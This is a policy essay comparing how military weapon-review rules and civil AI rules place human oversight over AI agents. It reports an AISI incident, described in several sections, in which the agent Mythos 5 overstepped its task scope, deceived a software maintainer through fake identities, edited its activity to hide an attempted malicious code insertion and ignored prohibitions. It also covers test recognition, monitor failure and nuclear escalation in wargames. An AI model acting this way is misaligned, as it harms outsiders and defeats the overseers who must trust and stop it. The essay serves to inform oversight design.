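In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

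AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from outsiders on the internet or not to deceive people. But the mistake does not explain all of the behavior, because in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. In weapons terms, the agent's kill box included everyone online, because AISI had given it the internet access it used. The agent did not break out of its test environment.

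AISI researchers then replayed the incident with simulated tools to test whether better information would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Agents on long tasks work partly from a summary of what they have already done. Before letting Mythos 5 continue, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

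When the researchers asked the same model directly after about four edits, it correctly answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. An officer who questioned such an agent before using it could therefore gain false confidence in it. However, an operator would normally put a prohibition in the agent's main instructions, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

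Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent set up for the exercise. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Anthropic found that Claude similarly tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet in other incidents. In the hospital example, an agent that was close to ending the intrusion might find equally weak reasons to treat the pump controller as a spare machine.

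Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common the behaviour was by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges with the misuse filters off, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. AISI (2026) nevertheless considers such failures relevant beyond testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

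The low rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models were more likely to identify the exercise as a test of their behaviour, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs, so it might act differently on a network it treated as real.

This matters because the directive requires realistic testing. Testers can reasonably expect a torpedo to steer the same way on a test range and in a war, because it cannot detect the difference. If an AI agent can, a good test result may show only how the agent behaves when it identifies a test.

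### What "stop" would mean

Supervision works only if the operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. The three commands in the hospital example differ in how much the operator can repair by stepping in late. The times below are invented.

| Action | Time to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Seconds | Messages that did not arrive |
| Delete an account | Hours, from a backup | Loss of work done since the backup |
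| Shut down the pump controller | Minutes, by restarting it | Harm to patients who missed a dose |

If the agent shuts down 200 machines in 20 seconds and the officer needs 30 seconds to notice and react, even a stop command that works perfectly would come too late for the pumps. A person supervising a Phalanx gun can also react too late.

Stopping an agent halfway can also leave things worse than letting it finish. Suppose the intruder has stolen the administrators' passwords and the agent starts by deleting the administrators' accounts. If the officer stops it then, the defenders may be locked out of a network that the intruder can still use. A command to stop a gun only has to end the firing, but a command to stop an agent therefore has to specify the condition in which it should leave the network.

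One remedy is to let the agent block addresses immediately but hold every shutdown for a minute so that a person can cancel it. This would give the officer a real chance to save the pumps. It would also give the intruder an extra minute on each machine, and the officer might still see the pump controller's name and notice nothing wrong.

In the British incident, AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left behind. Shutting down the first agent would not have removed the messages or the accounts.

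The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch these runs as they happened. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning would seem to be an improvement and would help meet the directive's requirement that staff be able to audit and explain the technology, but poor reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

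### When a new instruction changes the mission

A substantial change to an approved weapon's mission requires a new senior review. Such a change often means loading a new target library or modifying the weapon's software, but an officer can change an agent's mission by typing a sentence. An agent ordered on Monday to end the intrusion might start attacking computers outside the base if it is ordered on Tuesday to make sure the intruder cannot return.

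If every new order counted as a new mission, senior officials would have to hold two reviews for a half-hour job. If no order counted, a single approval would cover anything that anyone later asked the agent to do. The second option is hard to defend under the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, which call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Someone would first have to list those uses for a general-purpose agent.

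Officials could instead approve a fixed set of tools and permissions and require a new review before anyone added to it. The agent could then receive Tuesday's order without a new review, but it could not reach computers outside the base. This is probably the most workable version of the rule. Its main weakness is that the wording of a task can change how an agent uses the permissions it already has.

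*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of this from simulated nuclear crises. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, while its opponent did the same. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

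GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Officials who had seen only the open-ended games might have approved it as a cautious model. The result also suggests a problem with using time limits as a safeguard. They stop a drone from wandering, but an agent that treats running out of time as failure may take drastic action just before the deadline. In the hospital example, an agent with one minute left might shut down half the network.

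Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of its scenario. The simulation also sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice through such accidents and once because Gemini deliberately chose it.

The models' actions matched the intentions they announced to their enemy about 70 per cent of the time. Because the game allowed bluffing, the mismatches are weak evidence that a model would mislead its own commander, for example by departing from a plan the commander had approved.

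Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data on language models, not on how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because the published works on nuclear strategy that models learn from discuss threats and resolve far more than how to live with defeat. This explanation is plausible, but neither they nor Payne could test it by changing the models' training data. Their main criticism does not affect the use of the games here, since someone reviewing an agent needs to know how language models behave.

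A supplier can also change an agent's behaviour without anyone changing its orders. In the AISI researchers' 100 scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks was 60 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Even if part of that drop came from the newer model recognising tests more often, the gap is too large to treat a new version as a routine update. A review rule for agents would have to count a new model as a substantial change, even if its permissions stayed the same.

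### Whether the definitions carry over

Tan thinks the definitions need an update rather than a complete overhaul, and there is a good case for this. The directive rests on the sound idea that a person hands over a limited task, testers measure how the machine performs within those limits, and someone answers for using it. All of this can apply to an agent. The base could list the hospital's machines, block the agent's access to them, cap the number of shutdowns and name the officer responsible. Horowitz's argument that a commander exercises judgment by authorising a mission would then cover the duty officer too.

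AISI concluded from its incident that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries, and that conclusion supports this approach. A force that applied it would need to trust the agent less, because most of the safety would come from the limits around it.

Tan also gives a reason in Just Security to doubt that the definitions fit. Individual weapons may become parts of a larger network of connected platforms, so most of the autonomy may no longer lie in the weapon. CSIS makes a similar argument about the programs that assign targets. Officials could review and approve every drone in such a network without examining the agent that directs them. A new directive could fix this by defining the system to include whatever chooses the targets. The House committee's proposal to extend the directive to mission planning would be a step in that direction.

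The open-ended range of an agent's possible actions is harder to fix. A Harpoon missile can hit the wrong ship, but it cannot invent a person and persuade a sailor to open a hatch. Its designers could list most of the ways it might fail because it can do so few things. AISI's job is to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models, but it did not anticipate the extent of what Mythos 5 did.

An agent also has to interpret its orders, which can make its errors harder to detect than a seeker's. Testers can count how often a seeker mistakes a lorry for a launcher. An agent that shut down all 400 machines would end the intrusion and so carry out its order to the letter. The loss of the pumps would still resemble what the directive calls an unintended engagement, because the officer never meant to affect them. But a test that measured only whether the agent removed the intruder would record a success.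 Testers would need to know what else the officer cared about, and the officer might not have thought of the hospital beforehand.

The more tightly users limit what an agent can do, therefore, the better the definitions fit it. They work tolerably for an agent with three commands, a known network and a cap on shutdowns, but not for one with administrator rights, access to the open internet and the ability to write its own programs, because nobody can usefully specify its targets or test its limits. However, tight limits also keep an agent from improvising, which it may need to do to keep up with an intruder who improvises.

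Naming a responsible officer is also difficult, because one person may have granted the agent's administrator rights months earlier, another may have typed the order, and a third may have been watching the screen. Under the tracing condition for meaningful human control, at least one of them must understand both what the agent can do and what its actions may cause. In the example, that person must know that an unremarkable machine on the network runs the hospital's pumps.

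## Where civil rules and developers place the human decision for AI systems

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write their own rules about which decisions a machine may take without a person. Some require someone to approve each decision, as an officer approves a target, while others let the machine act within limits and rely on someone to stop it. Civil regulators have an advantage over armed forces because many mistakes in civil life, unlike a missile strike, can be put right, for example by cancelling a wrong prescription.

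### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a targeting program.

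The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current online text, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to overrule the system in any particular case, and to stop it in a way that leaves it "in a safe state". For an AI agent defending a base's network, a safe state might be one in which the defenders can still log in.

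Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. This makes it about as flexible as the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under this article alone, an employer could let software reject job applications while an employee supervised it, although data protection law may require more.

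The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are obvious users of such systems, on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. There is no record yet of how well the article works in practice.

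### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. A promise of human oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can adopt the system on the assurance that someone will catch its mistakes, and can blame that person afterwards.

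Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification before the agency could use the system.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that the Act also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and treats oversight mainly as a way to deal with the risks that remain. Oversight can also work in the right conditions. West Point cadets, for example, usually resisted wrong advice about an aircraft when they could check it against a guide. If lawmakers dropped the oversight requirement, agencies might keep using the same algorithms with nobody checking them.

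These replies show that human oversight is worth having, but they do not provide the evidence Green demands. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors overseers catch. An overseer could have every ability the article lists and still approve almost everything.

### Utah's acne pilot

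Utah can relax its own rules for a company that wants to try out an AI service. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health, a New York company, may for 12 months let its AI prescribe acne treatments. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates how severe the acne is. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it must refer severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

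Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds. The stages below come from the company's description, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | What physicians do | Closest military arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | An officer approves each target that software proposes |
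| Up to 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A search weapon attacks, and the force assesses each strike |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | An approved autonomous weapon is in service, and the force collects data on its performance |

In the second stage, a physician may not see a prescription until a week after the AI issued it, when the patient has already started the treatment. A sailor supervising an air-defence gun, by contrast, can stop it while it is firing. The physician's delay is tolerable because the patient can stop using a cream. A force that assesses a strike can learn something for the next one but cannot undo the damage.

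By the last stage, the AI works much like a weapon sent to search a kill box. People have decided in advance which patients it may treat and what it may prescribe, and it then decides individual cases by itself.

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Nolla announced the pilot on 5 October, so the final stage cannot begin before late December.

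These tests are informative but small. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the state can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be poor evidence for a riskier drug. The monthly sample can also miss mistakes. If the AI writes five wrong prescriptions in a month, a random 10 per cent sample has about a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. A physician would learn of a side effect, but might not learn of a treatment that merely failed to work.

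Utah has set higher thresholds for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania.

The approach has critics. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the AI must refer some cases to a physician, such as those with conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always request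 one. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the stages themselves, because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

A physician who has approved hundreds of good prescriptions in a row may stop looking closely, so continuous review is not always better. A stronger concern is that early results may not predict later ones, because patients may differ or the company may change the software. Nolla and the state must both sign any change to the plan incorporated in their agreement. The Pentagon has a similar rule requiring a new review for a substantially changed weapon. Whether a retrained model would need both signatures depends on how precisely the plan describes the model.

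The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude its legal liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. A patient harmed by the AI therefore has a named company to sue, whereas the relatives of someone killed by a drone that had passed every review may have no one to sue. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had criticised the Doctronic pilot for allowing such disclaimers and for lacking an independent evaluation.

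### A scale for AI agents

An AI that only prescribes acne cream is easy to put into stages. A general-purpose agent is harder, because it may write a program, send an email and delete a database within the same hour, and its user may want to supervise each action differently.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role. An *operator* directs everything the agent does. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An *observer* can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

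The observer's position is close to that of a sailor supervising an automatic gun. The approver's has no clear military equivalent, because an officer who approves every target sees all of them, while Feng and colleagues' approver sees only the actions that the agent or a preset rule flags for approval. An agent that did not recognise a hospital's pump controller might shut it down without asking. Users can set conditions for approval in advance, but only for dangers they have thought of. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless approvals" and what should happen after someone presses the off switch.

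An agent's autonomy level does not indicate how much harm it could do, since a user in the observer role might be watching an agent that sorts photographs or one that runs a power station. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore rates an agent's "agency" (what it is able to do) separately from the user's role. Reversibility belongs under agency because it depends on the tool and the effort needed to undo the action. For example, a deleted database is equally hard to recover whether or not a person approved the deletion.

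Reversibility plays a small part in weapons doctrine because most attacks are permanent. The closest provision in the American directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from senior review, but that exemption depends on the kind of force used rather than on whether the damage can be undone. An agent that permanently erased a hospital's records might qualify for it.

### How people supervise coding agents

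Programmers were among the first people to supervise agents in large numbers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop checking each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Air-defence crews went through a similar change, though mostly because designers had automated their tasks.

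That explanation is plausible, but the figures could have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, on which any agent needs more correction, and people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they become experienced. The figures also do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Much of the supervision therefore depended on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

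In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. A developer could test whether users catch harmful requests by planting some, just as a military force could plant errors among proposed targets.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in programming than in war. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its developer platform were irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones, and a user who had turned off approvals would not be asked to approve any of them.

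### What Microsoft and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers are also trying to train models to accept human authority. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that it wants to use for its own models from 2027. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. According to the magazine THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In the British test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 worked around the rules instead.

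On 29 October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version adds a principle that models should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Under the Spec's "chain of command", OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A military commander likewise works within rules of engagement set by a superior.

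OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's intent. OpenAI now treats that ability as a way to keep a model under human direction. A model that understood why its user wanted an intruder removed might spare the hospital's pumps without being told to, but it would also have more opportunity to misread what the user wanted.

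Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, considers OpenAI's new Model Spec similar to the old one in practice. His main new criticism is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be a hard case.

Both documents describe what a company wants, but training may not achieve it. In replays of the British incident, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to. A stop button like the one Article 14 requires is therefore safer if it works without the model's cooperation.

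### Staged trust and review before use

Armed forces could borrow Utah's approach. The American directive does not require a period in which people approve every target before a weapon may choose its own. A force could run a search drone's software alongside human crews, record what it would have attacked and compare its choices with theirs. The force could then let the drone attack unaided in the conditions where the software had done well.

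The method would be harder to apply to weapons. Physicians see acne every day, but a force at peace may see no enemy launchers. In war, the enemy will change its camouflage once it learns what the drone looks for. Crews also misidentify targets, so a drone's identifications could match theirs and be wrong. A trial of this kind would still reveal some mistakes before they killed anyone.

Civil rules mostly lack an equivalent of the Pentagon's two senior reviews. The AI Act requires suppliers to have a high-risk system assessed before they sell it, but lets most suppliers of stand-alone systems do the assessment themselves. Utah's officials, by contrast, must approve each stage of the acne pilot, although the agreement states that this is not an endorsement of the technology. Microsoft has a process closer to the military one. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, teams must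 notify the company's central Office of Responsible AI about uses that could affect people's safety, rights or life opportunities, and must then take extra steps. But that office is part of the company, just as the Pentagon's reviewers are part of the department that wants the weapon.

Green's proposal would go further than any of these, because the public would see the evidence before an agency could use the system. Publishing everything about a weapon would help an enemy defeat it, but the Pentagon could publish how often its reviewers reject weapons, or how many planted errors its officers catch, without revealing how any weapon works.
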